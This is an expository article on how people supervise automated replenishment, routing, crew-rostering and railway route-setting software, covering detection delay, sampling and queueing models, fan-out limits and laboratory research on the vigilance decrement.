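# Human monitoring of automated logistics and scheduling systems

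## What the supervisor of an automated schedule is asked to do

Shops, delivery firms, airlines and railways use software to plan the movement of goods, vehicles, crews and trains. Most also keep a person in charge of the software, who watches its plans and corrects the bad ones. Engineers call this supervisory control. The software carries out the task, while the supervisor sets goals, watches and steps in when needed. The supervisor's job title may be planner, dispatcher, signaller or store manager. Most research on this role belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the field's early theory came from chemical plants and cockpits, so it may not fully apply to a delivery round or a staff roster.

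### Four kinds of system

A replenishment system decides how much of each product to order for each shop or warehouse, and when. It forecasts sales, compares the forecast with the stock on hand and on its way, and sends an order to the supplier, in many retail chains every day. Alibaba owns the stock of more than 100,000 products sold on Tmall, its online shopping platform, and keeps it in about 20 main warehouses. *DeepStock* (2026), a paper on the software that does the ordering, reports over a million pairs of product and warehouse that need a regular decision. A planner who spent ten seconds on each pair would need about 2,800 hours to review them all once. Planners of a large range therefore look mostly at totals and at a queue of exception alerts, which are messages that flag one decision or event for human attention.

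Routing and dispatch software assigns loads to vehicles and sets the order of each vehicle's stops. A grocery fleet may get one plan before the morning shift, while a courier firm may get a new one whenever an order comes in. The dispatcher sees routes on a map, a list of stops with predicted arrival times, and a warning colour on vehicles running late.

Crew rostering is slower, and airlines typically publish a roster for a month at a time. The software assigns named people to flights, trains or shifts, within rules on working hours, rest and qualifications. When a pilot calls in sick on the day, a related program proposes fixes within minutes. The crew controller sees a chart with a row for each person and a bar for each duty, along with a list of duties that lack crew and rules that the roster breaks.

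Automatic route setting on a railway uses the timetable and the trains' positions to set the points and clear the signals ahead of each train. At a junction, it therefore also determines which train goes first, perhaps every minute or two if the junction is busy. A separate safety system, the interlocking, prevents conflicting routes, so a poor decision usually causes delay and seldom affects safety. Signallers, whom researchers have observed in real control rooms, see each new route light up on a track diagram.

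### From noticing to correcting

Suppose a refrigerator fails overnight and a shop's staff throw away forty cases of milk, but nobody corrects the stock record. The software still counts the forty cases as stock and orders none. The store manager has to notice, among several hundred order lines, that the milk order is zero. The manager then has to work out why, since a zero could also come from a low forecast or a supplier's holiday, and choose a correction. An override, which means changing or rejecting the system's decision, brings milk tomorrow but leaves the forty missing cases on the record, where they will distort later orders. Correcting the record removes the cause. Either correction has to reach the system before the supplier's cut-off, say at noon.

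A mistake at any of these steps can leave a shelf empty. One manager never looked, and another looked but blamed the forecast. A third ordered milk by hand but didn't correct the false count, and ran out later in the week. A fourth did everything right, but at ten past twelve, after the cut-off. Investigators who start from the empty shelf will record all four cases as failures of human oversight, though they call for different remedies. A louder alert would help the first manager but not the fourth. Detection delay, the time between an error's first effect and a person recognising it as an error, covers only the early part of the job. It ends when the manager realises that the zero is a mistake, and the cut-off may already have passed by then.

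### What goes wrong in a schedule

The milk order was an input error, because the software calculated correctly from a false record. Such records seem to be common. McDaniel (2026), an adviser at the research firm Gartner, spoke with dozens of supply chain executives at two conferences and reports that all of them brought up data quality. Many companies find that staff do not fill in a field properly, and many find that its values differ between regions even when staff do.

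Other errors come from constraints that nobody gave the software. For example, the loading bay may be too low for the new lorries, or the only technician who can open the cold store may be on leave. MacCarthy (2006), in *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, doubts that planners can write every constraint into the model. He argues that in a complex plant it is often unrealistic to predict the availability of people, materials and machines as precisely as a schedule requires, and he names this as an area where human judgement is most often needed. He writes about factories, but the point seems to hold at least as well for lorries, which are exposed to weather and traffic.

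A schedule can also be out of date because conditions have changed, such as when a bridge closes or a competitor shuts down and its customers go elsewhere. According to *DeepStock*, Alibaba aims to retrain its ordering software every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data, so the software's newest training data on demand can be about six weeks old by the next training run.

Scheduling software is designed to minimise or maximise a quantity called the objective. A schedule can score very well on this measure and still serve the firm badly. For example, routing software that minimises kilometres may give the same driver the worst round every day until the driver resigns. MacCarthy notes that scheduling theory typically uses a single measure, such as the average time a job takes, whereas a real firm may have several objectives that conflict or change quickly.

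The software may not register a fault in any of these cases, because its exception alerts generally draw on the same records, constraints and objective as the schedule. An alert about the milk would need a second source, such as till records showing that milk sales have suddenly stopped. This is the best argument for having a supervisor, since a person in the shop may know about the broken refrigerator. It also means that the supervisor has to find the errors that the system helps least with.

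### Why a bad schedule looks like a good one

A bad roster is harder to spot than a stopped conveyor because it looks like a good one, with every box filled and every coded rule satisfied.

The supervisor also cannot check a schedule against the right answer, because there is seldom just one. A van with ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders, and many of these will be nearly as short as the best. An odd-looking route may be a mistake or a saving that no dispatcher would have thought of. Checking is harder still when software learns its own rules for ordering stock. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the standard form of deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error against a score, can produce stock orders that are hard to interpret. Alibaba's engineers partly addressed this by building in a bias towards sensible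 stock behaviour.

The effects of a poor schedule also appear late. An order that is too small today empties a shelf next week, and a roster that uses up the reserve crews does no harm until the first storm. In the meantime, staff may hide the problem. MacCarthy observes that drawing up the schedule can be a small part of a human scheduler's work compared with getting it carried out, which includes finding missing parts and people. If staff do this well, a poor schedule and a decent one can lead to similar results that week, so the supervisor learns little about which one the software produced.

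### Hits, misses and false alarms

A supervisor's work can be scored, at least in theory. Suppose the software issues 1,000 orders and 20 of them are wrong. The supervisor flags 50 for correction and lets the rest through.

| | Supervisor flags it | Supervisor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order is wrong | 15 hits | 5 misses | 20 |
| Order is sound | 35 false alarms | 945 correct passes | 980 |
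| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The supervisor catches 15 of the 20 wrong orders, a hit rate of 75%, and mistakenly flags 35 of the 980 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of under 4%. Even with that low false-alarm rate, only 15 of the 50 flags (30%) point to a real error. If the software improves until only 2 orders in 1,000 are wrong, and the supervisor's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, every 1,000 orders will produce on average 1.5 hits and about 36 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 25 will be right. The supervisor could sensibly conclude that flagging orders is a waste of time. Flagging less would reduce the false alarms, but it would also let more of the rare errors through.

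Filling in such a table is easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter plants the errors. It is much harder at work, because once a planner changes an order, the original never runs, so nobody finds out for certain whether the change was a hit or a false alarm.

### Approving decisions and overseeing a system

Some systems recommend an order and wait for a person to approve it. Others send the order themselves while a person watches and can intervene. A slow or distracted supervisor causes delays in the first kind of system, because orders aren't sent without approval, and lets errors through in the second, because orders are sent unless someone stops them.

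Managers say they prefer to have people approve AI's decisions. RELEX Solutions' *RELEX Report* (2026), a survey of 514 retail, manufacturing and supply chain leaders by a company that sells planning software, found that 54% want AI to recommend and people to make the final decision, while 10% would trust it to decide alone. In a survey of 1,000 executives by the consultancy Capgemini, described in MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*, 84% said people must keep the authority to validate AI decisions. Both surveys measure attitudes, but meaningful approval is difficult at high volume. A supervisor who approves 1,000 orders in an hour has 3.6 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to check it.

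How far firms have handed decisions over to software is less certain. McDaniel, drawing on conversations, wrote in June 2026 that the share of supply chain work that firms have automated "isn't clear", though it is much larger than four years earlier, and that executives described very little of it as autonomous. Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 supply chain leaders in November 2025 and found that 17% were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes around AI, while 83% were adding it step by step. Capgemini reports that 22% of organisations have tried or adopted AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, up from 16% in 2025, but it counts a small trial the same as full use. Averages like these don't show that some firms have handed decisions over completely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that by October 2025 Alibaba's software managed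 replenishment for all of the company's own Tmall products. Compared with a simulation of the old method, the full rollout shortened the time that stock sat in the warehouse by one to two days with no rise in stockouts.

Analysts' forecasts do not settle the matter. In March 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2031 supply chains would resolve 60% of disruptions without human intervention. IT-Online's *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (2026) reports the same firm's October forecast that by 2030 only 5% of organisations automating their planning would make at least 10% of planning decisions autonomously. Both could come true, since one concerns disruptions and the other planning decisions, but they leave very different impressions. Whether an organisation reaches 10% also depends on what it counts as one decision. A retailer that counts every order line could pass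 10% with automatic replenishment alone, while one that counts kinds of decision might not. IT-Online reports that Gartner considers replenishment easier to automate than network design or inventory policy, which fits the Alibaba case. Neither forecast covers crews or trains, and railways have used automatic route setting for decades.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how automation changes the supervisor's job, describes a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support. Mostly this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

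An operator who takes over from the automation needs more skill than usual, because something unusual has happened. Yet skills fade without use, and operators learn a process by running it and seeing the results. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

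Drawing on laboratory work, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Even someone who could would be unable to check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because the firm installed it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to judge them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. To make checking possible, the computer would have to use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even if that made it less efficient. She also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then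 had to check the computer as well.

This is an argument with some studies behind it, and it concerns process plants and flight decks. The part about the fine timing of hand movements matters little to a planner, but the part about knowledge applies well to scheduling. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it: unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or looking for. The task is "impossible", though, only if the designer can fully specify the decisions. If MacCarthy is right, scheduling decisions often can't be fully specified, and a dispatcher who knows about the low loading bay can beat software that lacks this information. So supervising a schedule is not strictly impossible, but the supervisor has to know where the model is incomplete, and the screen does not show this.

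### Load, visibility and timescale

Three things make it hard for a supervisor to catch errors. The first is cognitive load, the demand that the task makes on attention and working memory. The second is visibility, or how much of the system's work the supervisor can see. The third is timescale. The software may act far faster than a person can think, and the consequences may come so late that nobody connects them with the decision. People who build such systems say the software is also getting faster. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) say that the time from detecting a disruption to acting on it has fallen from days to minutes. Metzger works for the software company SAP.

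Each obstacle makes the others worse. A dispatcher might oversee forty vans with software that revises the plan every two minutes. Forty routes are too many to read, so the screen shows a summary that leaves out the reasons for each route. When a route looks odd, the dispatcher has to work out those reasons by hand. If that takes five minutes, the other thirty-nine vans go unwatched and the software replaces the plan twice, so the route may no longer be in the plan. If the route was wrong, a driver may already have followed it, and the correction has to account for a van in the wrong town. Showing more detail would make odd routes easier to diagnose but give the dispatcher more to read. Slowing the software down would give the dispatcher more time, but the firm bought it to respond quickly.

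## Theory: how often a person must look and how much one person can check

Since the 1950s, psychologists and engineers have tried to calculate how often a person must check something that changes, and how many such things one person can monitor. Their formulas are simple, and most assume conditions that a busy planning office does not meet. They are still useful as limits, because if a dispatcher could not keep up with forty vans even under ideal conditions, training or encouragement will not be enough.

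### Faster signals need more looks

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) started from the fact that a person can look closely at only one place at a time. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, they treated someone watching several dials as a single channel that reads one dial after another, and worked out how often the person must look at each dial.

Their answer came from a theorem in communications engineering. If a signal contains no rise and fall faster than W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. If the queue of lorries outside a warehouse can build up and clear within an hour but no faster, a dispatcher who wants to follow it has to look at least every half hour. One who looks only on the hour might see three lorries every time and never learn that there are twelve at half past.

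Each look also takes time, and a more precise reading takes longer. Senders and colleagues wrote the length of a look as K log₂(A/E) + C, where A is the typical size of the signal's swings, E is the typical reading error the observer can tolerate, K is the time to take in one bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes. Multiplying this by 2W gives the share of the observer's time that the dial takes up. A signal that moves twice as fast therefore needs twice the time, while halving the tolerated error only adds K to each look. The shares of separate dials add up. A dial that needs a half-second look every five seconds takes a tenth of the observer's time, so ten such dials would take all of it.

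Practised observers come close to this pattern. In the experiment, people watched four meters whose needles moved at random at different speeds, and pressed a button when a needle passed a set limit. In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, a review for the US Navy, Moray (1980) reports that beginners scanned the meters in various ways, such as going clockwise. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as the theorem predicts, and became less and less aware of where they were looking.

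The close fit was partly due to the experiment's design. Senders and colleagues point out that the observers only had to notice when a signal left its limits, not reconstruct it. How often they looked at each needle matched its speed because all the needles swung equally far and had equally wide limits. A needle with narrower limits would have needed more looks than another moving at the same speed. They also argued that the time until the next look should depend on the last reading, so that a needle close to its limit gets another look sooner. Likewise, a stock planner checks again sooner on a shop with half a day's milk left than on one with two weeks' rice.

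Moray adds that the pattern may appear only when people are working near their limit. Another researcher, using a similar task, did not find it, and suggested that people with effort to spare invent conscious routines, which fit the theorem less well. Moray also describes a conflict between looking often and looking long. The radar operators he and a colleague filmed seldom looked at one board of written information, but looked for a long time when they did, probably because it held a lot and was hard to read. Planning screens full of small type probably have the same effect, and people miss whatever happens elsewhere during such a long look.

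### When each look has a price

In 1970, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how often a supervisor should look at a system when each look takes time or money. The best interval balances the time or money spent on looking against the harm of acting on old information.

In a simplified version, a look costs c, and acting on old information costs an extra a per minute for every minute since the last look. With a look every T minutes, the average cost per minute is c/T for looking plus aT/2 for the age of the information. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens at T = √(2c/a), so a look that costs four times as much should come half as often. If a look costs $2 of a planner's time and a is one cent, the best interval is 20 minutes, at a total cost of 20 cents a minute. Looking every 10 minutes or every 40 minutes costs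 25 cents a minute, so a moderately wrong interval does little harm.

In practice, the loss from old information stops growing at some point, because the last look eventually becomes useless as a guide to the present. If the time and effort of looking outweigh the loss it can prevent before then, the best policy is never to look. Planners who have stopped opening a slow, awkward screen may therefore be responding reasonably to the effort it takes, rather than being lazy.

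In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) compared people's choices with the best strategy. Participants predicted a smoothly wandering signal at their own pace and decided how far ahead to predict before taking another reading. Their score combined a penalty for each reading with the squared error of the predictions. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways. For example, they tended to avoid long intervals between readings even when those were best. The researchers also worked out what kind of signal would have made each person's choices closest to ideal, and used its difference from the real signal to measure how far those choices were from the best strategy.

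People therefore do not always look too little. But these participants had a good reason to look, since every reading improved their next prediction, and a planner watching software that is nearly always right has much less reason. Moray points out that the calculation also leaves out the extra work of estimating the right interval and noticing when it is over, which the supervisor has to do in addition to watching.

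### How long an error survives

Sampling theory applies to quantities that change gradually, because it relies on a limit on how fast they change. A false stock record appears instantly, so there is no such limit. For such errors, the important factors are how soon someone checks the record and whether the check catches the mistake.

Suppose a planner checks a schedule every T minutes, and each check catches an existing error with probability p. The error begins at a random moment, so the first check comes T/2 minutes later on average. Catching it takes 1/p checks on average, which means 1/p − 1 failed checks, and each failed check adds another T minutes. The mean detection delay, for an error that takes effect as soon as it begins, is T/2 + T(1/p − 1), or more simply:

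T(1/p − 1/2)

If the planner checks every 60 minutes and each check has a 50% chance of catching an error, an error lasts 90 minutes on average before the planner catches it. Software that makes ten decisions a minute will have made 900 by then, and all of them may be wrong if the error is in something they share, such as a price list. One error in eight gets past three checks in a row, and by the third check it has been present for two and a half hours on average.

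If a manager asks for more frequent checks and the planner checks every 30 minutes with the same care, the formula gives a shorter mean delay of 45 minutes, but the work doubles. If the planner has no more time and makes each check half as thorough, so that p falls to 0.25, the mean delay rises to 105 minutes, which is longer than it was with the original, less frequent checks.

The calculation assumes that an error which survives one check is just as likely to be caught at the next. Suppose two firms each catch half of all errors at the first check. In the first firm, every error has an even chance of being caught at each check. In the second, half the errors are obvious and the rest look normal. Testing a single round of checks would give the same result in both firms, but in the second, errors that survive the first check survive every later one, so the mean delay has no limit. Real errors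 probably fall between these cases, because a planner who has found a good explanation for an odd number will tend to accept it again an hour later. Repeating a check then catches fewer errors than the formula predicts, and a different kind of check or a different person would catch more than another repeat.

### How many decisions fit into a day

Suppose a planner receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each if the planner does nothing else. If a proper check takes four minutes, because the planner has to open the sales history and call the shop, the planner can check 120 of them, or 30%. If 8 of the 400 are wrong and the planner picks which ones to check at random, even perfect checks would find only 2.4 of the 8 on average. Checking all 400 properly would take nearly 27 hours, which is more than three people can do in a full working day.

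The planner could instead give every recommendation a 72-second look, which is better if a short look catches more than 30% of errors. It may well catch that share of crude mistakes, such as an order for 10,000 cases instead of 100, but probably not of orders that are wrong because a shop's refrigerator has failed, since finding that out takes a phone call.

Choosing which recommendations to check can help much more. If a ranking by risk put 6 of the 8 errors among the top 120, a person would find 6 with the same day's work. But a risk score based on the same false stock record as the milk order would rank that order among the safest of the day.

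### Waiting for attention

A supervisor with enough total time for every check may still be busy when one is needed. Senders and colleagues suggested treating attention as a queue with one server, so that when two dials need checking at the same time, one has to wait. Requests that reach a dispatcher at random also queue, and how long they wait depends on utilisation, the share of the dispatcher's time that requests take up.

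The mean wait takes only a few steps to derive. Let S be the average length of a check and U the utilisation. A new request finds N others ahead of it on average, counting the one in progress. If the lengths of the checks vary at random in the way that queueing models usually assume, each of these takes S minutes on average to clear, so the mean wait W is N × S. The average number of requests present also equals their rate of arrival multiplied by the time each one stays, which is W + S. Since the rate of arrival multiplied by S is the utilisation, this gives W = U(W + S), and therefore:

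W = S × U / (1 − U)

For checks that take four minutes on average, the results are as follows.

| Utilisation | Requests per hour | Mean wait before the check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 4 minutes |
| 70% | 10.5 | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 12 | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 13.5 | 36 minutes |

At 70% utilisation, the dispatcher is idle for almost a third of the time, but requests still wait nine minutes because random arrivals bunch together. Three more requests an hour nearly quadruple the wait. If every check took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. The planner with 400 recommendations is far beyond that point, because 50 arrive every hour and the planner has time to check only 15.

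How serious a nine-minute wait is depends on the software. It hardly matters for a roster that the airline will publish next week. Routing software that revises its plan every two minutes will have replaced the plan four times before the dispatcher begins to look.

Firms that plan for high utilisation may also get lower-quality work. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The queueing curve rises smoothly through 70%, so this figure is a rule of thumb from experiments and may differ for other kinds of work.

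### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers who work on robots and drones have their own measure of capacity, called fan-out, which is the number of vehicles that one person can supervise at once. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to bring it back to standard. The formula is:

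fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a van runs well for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a dispatcher's time, the fan-out is 10. While the dispatcher deals with one van, the other nine run by themselves.

Each van needs 5 minutes of the dispatcher's attention out of every 50, so ten vans take up all of the dispatcher's time. That works only if each van needs help just as the dispatcher finishes with the last one. If vans need help at random times, some will have to queue. A firm that wanted to keep its dispatchers at 70% utilisation would give each of them seven vans.

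Cummings and Mitchell refined the formula by adding waiting time (WT), which includes the time a vehicle spends in the queue and the time during which nobody has noticed that it needs help:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the vans in the example wait ten minutes on average, the fan-out drops from 10 to 4.

To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated military drones. The drones flew their missions by themselves, and the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Waiting in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waiting because the operator had not noticed the problem averaged 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one, where plans had to change more often.

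With the waits included, estimated capacity in the busier session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% even in the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones that needed help.

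Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little. The researchers also assumed that an inactive operator had not noticed a problem, so anyone who thought about it before clicking was counted as unaware. But the unnoticed waits were more than seven times as long as the waits in the queue, and this miscounting probably can't explain the whole difference. If it can't, making problems easier to notice would increase capacity more than handling requests faster.

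The refined formula uses waiting time as an input, but waiting time depends on how many vehicles a person handles, which is the number the formula is supposed to produce. Waits measured with four drones are likely to be too short for ten. Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), identifies a related fault in neglect time, which mixes what the robot can do with how the person divides attention. If researchers measure it by how long people leave a robot alone, a distracted person will lengthen it, and the formula will give a higher capacity for that person. Perkins separates the two parts and reports that the new model predicted fan-out much better than the older ones in three experiments, and that the older ones were too optimistic. He also found that one person can handle more robots by commanding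 them in groups, but sees and steers each one less well.

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six professional drone pilots to supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that showed the fleet above a miniature of the site. The pilots could keep track of what was happening with 5 to 10 drones. With more, they began to wait for the system to report problems. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and the result may not apply to delivery vans. But the change in method matters as much as the number, because a supervisor who only responds to alerts will find only the errors that the software can detect.

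Both fan-out formulas fail when many vehicles need help at once. Suppose a bridge closes and all ten vans need a new route. The first gets help immediately, the tenth waits 45 minutes, and the average wait is more than 22 minutes. With forty vans, the last would wait over three hours. The original formula doesn't reflect these delays because one bad morning barely changes the average neglect time over a month. The refined formula includes waiting, but waits measured on ordinary days will be far shorter than those on the day the bridge closes.

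Cummings and Mitchell state that their model covers independent vehicles, but vehicles that share a schedule are seldom independent, because a storm, a closed depot or a map fault affects many of them at once. If each of forty vans independently needs help 2% of the time, two or more will need it at once for about 19% of the day. If their troubles have a single cause, all forty will need help in the same three or four working hours and hardly at all for the rest of the month. The dispatcher's average workload is the same in both cases, so a firm that staffs for the average will have dispatchers who are bored on most days and overwhelmed on the worst.

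### Decisions that come too fast and results that come too late

Most complaints about pace concern software that acts faster than people can check it. If software makes ten decisions a minute, as in the earlier example, and a planner checks it hourly, each error will affect 300 decisions on average before the planner finds it, even if the planner catches every error at the first check. Slower software or more frequent checks would reduce this number.

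Neither would help with consequences that arrive late. Suppose a retailer orders goods every day from a supplier six weeks away by sea, and someone enters the wrong pack size. Nothing looks wrong until the first container arrives. Detection delay is measured from this first effect, so a planner who recognises the mistake as soon as the container is opened has a detection delay of zero, even though about forty more wrong orders are already at sea.

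By then, the cause may also be hard to find. Moray notes that in a complex system, an output generally has several possible causes. In six weeks, the retailer may have changed prices, run a promotion and updated its forecasting software, and any of these could explain a full warehouse. Late results also make corrections harder. A planner who sees an empty shelf may order more, see no change the next day and order again, and then receive both orders together. Experiments on delayed feedback have repeatedly found this kind of mistake.

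Small errors take even longer to show, because ordinary variation hides them. Suppose a courier firm delivers about 100 parcels late on a normal day, with typical swings of 20 either way, and a new setting in the routing software adds 5 more. Nobody could tell after one day. The average over n days has a typical error of 20/√n, which falls to 2.5 after 64 days. The extra 5 are then twice the typical error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If the firm retrained its software every month and a half, as Alibaba aims to do with its ordering software, it would replace the faulty version before it had enough data to detect the fault. The next version might have the same fault, and the firm would have to start counting again.

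A supervisor who judges early can still prevent most of the damage, but has little evidence to go on. Bad decisions accumulate while the supervisor waits for better evidence.

### When good and bad schedules look the same

The calculations so far assume that a supervisor who looks has some chance of seeing an error, but some errors cannot be seen by looking. Suppose a good state and a bad state produce exactly the same display. Whatever rule the supervisor follows, the response can depend only on the display and on what the supervisor already knows. If that knowledge is also the same in both states, the supervisor will flag them equally often. The hit rate then equals the false-alarm rate, which is no better than guessing.

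The milk order is such a case. The screen shows forty cases in stock and an order of zero, whether the forty cases are in the refrigerator or have been thrown away. A manager who questions a random tenth of such lines will find a tenth of the errors and also question a tenth of the correct orders. Looking at the screen for longer or having a second manager look at it won't change this. The manager can do better only with information from outside the screen, such as what is actually in the refrigerator.

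Some displays hide information by summarising it. An average delay of 6 minutes across forty vans could mean that every van is 6 minutes late, or that thirty-nine are on time and one is four hours late. The system still has the details, and the dispatcher can see them by opening the full list, but that takes time.

An error can also lie in the combination of two screens that each look fine. One screen might show that the cold store needs a technician on Tuesday, and the other that a certain technician is on leave that day. To see the problem, a planner must connect the two screens and remember that nobody else can open the cold store. Moray estimates that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, but no more than about three when new items keep replacing old ones. A planner who pages through dozens of rosters will therefore miss many such combinations, even though the software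 displays every fact needed to find them.

Forecasts are harder to check, because a forecast that is too low can limit sales and so appear correct. Suppose customers would buy 120 loaves a day, but the software predicts 95 and orders 95. The shop sells out and the tills record 95 sales, just as they would if customers had wanted exactly 95 loaves. The time of the last sale would distinguish the two cases, since a shop that sells its last loaf at two in the afternoon has probably lost some customers, but a daily total doesn't include that time.

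Most errors leave some trace, but the trace may be weak evidence. If a shop normally sells forty cartons of milk a day, three days without a sale is almost proof of a false stock record. For a spice that sells once a week on average, a three-day gap happens by chance about 65% of the time. The planner would have to wait three weeks for that probability to fall to about 5%, making chance an unlikely explanation. An exception alert set to go off after three days without a sale would therefore be useless for the spice, even though it would work very well for milk.

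### Where practice departs from the models

Some of these models' assumptions make the supervisor's position look worse than it is. Experienced planners know which shops keep poor records and which suppliers deliver late, so they may find far more than the 2.4 errors in 8 expected from random checks. They also hear about errors from other people. A driver whose vehicle can't fit under the loading bay, for example, will phone the dispatcher within minutes. Errors also differ in size, and a planner who catches the two largest may have prevented most of the loss.

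Other assumptions overstate how much one person can check. Supervisors can't spend all of an eight-hour day on checks, because they also answer phones, attend meetings and correct the problems they find. They lose more time whenever they switch between problems, because they have to remember what they were doing and what the new problem is about. Cummings and Mitchell discuss this lost time but could not separate it from the rest of the interaction time, so nobody knows how much of a four-minute check is spent on switching.

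The models also assume that the quality of a check stays constant, but with people it probably varies. When twenty requests are waiting, a dispatcher can shorten the queue by spending one minute on each instead of four. The wait will then be much shorter than the queueing formula predicts, but the dispatcher will be less likely to catch an error. Only the wait shows up in the firm's statistics, so a manager who judged the workload by the length of the queue would conclude that the dispatcher was coping well.

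## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable automation

Psychologists have found in laboratory experiments that people miss more the longer they keep watch, whereas queueing and sampling models assume that a person checks equally well all day. They have also found that people with other work to do check software less when it seems dependable. Such experiments are good at isolating causes but are a poorer guide to how many errors a planner misses at work, since many participants are students who have little practice and face no consequences for missing errors.

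### Mackworth's clock

Radar operators in the Second World War spent hours watching their screens for faint, infrequent signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to imitate this task and published his results in 1948. His participants, mostly young servicemen, watched a pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second, but twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and the participants had to report each double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in every half hour after that. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement.

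As Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch an uneventful display effectively for more than half an hour comes from research of this kind. Mackworth's results were less drastic than the claim, since participants still caught more than 70% of the double jumps in their last half hour.

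### Why people miss more as time passes

A watcher may catch fewer signals for several reasons, and each leaves a different pattern in the results.

| What changes during the watch | Hits | False alarms | Very obvious signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals and harmless events become harder to tell apart | Fall | Rise | Still caught |
| The watcher wants stronger evidence before reporting | Fall | Fall | Still caught |
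| Attention lapses more often | Fall | Usually fall | Missed during a lapse |

Some psychologists think that watching is hard work and exhausts a limited supply of attention, so that signals become harder to tell from harmless events. If they are right, harder tasks should produce a steeper decline. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) cites experiments that found this, and reports that lack of sleep seems to make the decline worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) reports that performance fell more when participants also had to hold information in working memory. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) object that exhaustion does not easily explain why a telephone call helps, and that the decline often begins too soon for exhaustion to be the cause.

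Others blame boredom, arguing that the task demands so little that people respond automatically and their minds wander. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment in which pilots flew a simulated approach and reported at intervals what they were thinking about. With more automation and nothing to do, they thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. But boredom does not easily explain why performance also declines in complex, engaging tasks, as Sharpe and Tyndall point out. A compromise theory is that people keep their full capacity but gradually lose control over where they direct it.

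A third possible explanation is that people begin a watch expecting more signals than there are, learn from experience how rare they are, and then want stronger evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports this. Participants at first reported more signals than the experimenter had presented, and their reports then fell towards the true number.

The evidence has shifted between these explanations more than once. According to Klein and Feltmate, a review in the 1970s concluded that people almost always become stricter, and that this often accounts for the whole decline in hits. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that in most of the 138 experimental conditions, people also became worse at telling signals from harmless events.

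Later critics replied that this second finding could be a statistical artifact. Suppose a watcher at first catches 80% of signals and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, then becomes stricter and catches only 60% of signals. If the watcher can still tell the two apart equally well, the false-alarm rate should fall to about 0.2% under the standard model. In a session with 200 harmless events, false alarms would fall from two to fewer than one, too small a change to notice. An experimenter who sees fewer hits and almost no change in false alarms could easily conclude that the watcher had become worse at telling signals from harmless events.

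To avoid this problem, the critics asked people to watch for names of four-legged animals, and mixed in names of other animals to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only these two kinds of word, the apparent loss of discrimination disappeared, but participants still became stricter about responding.

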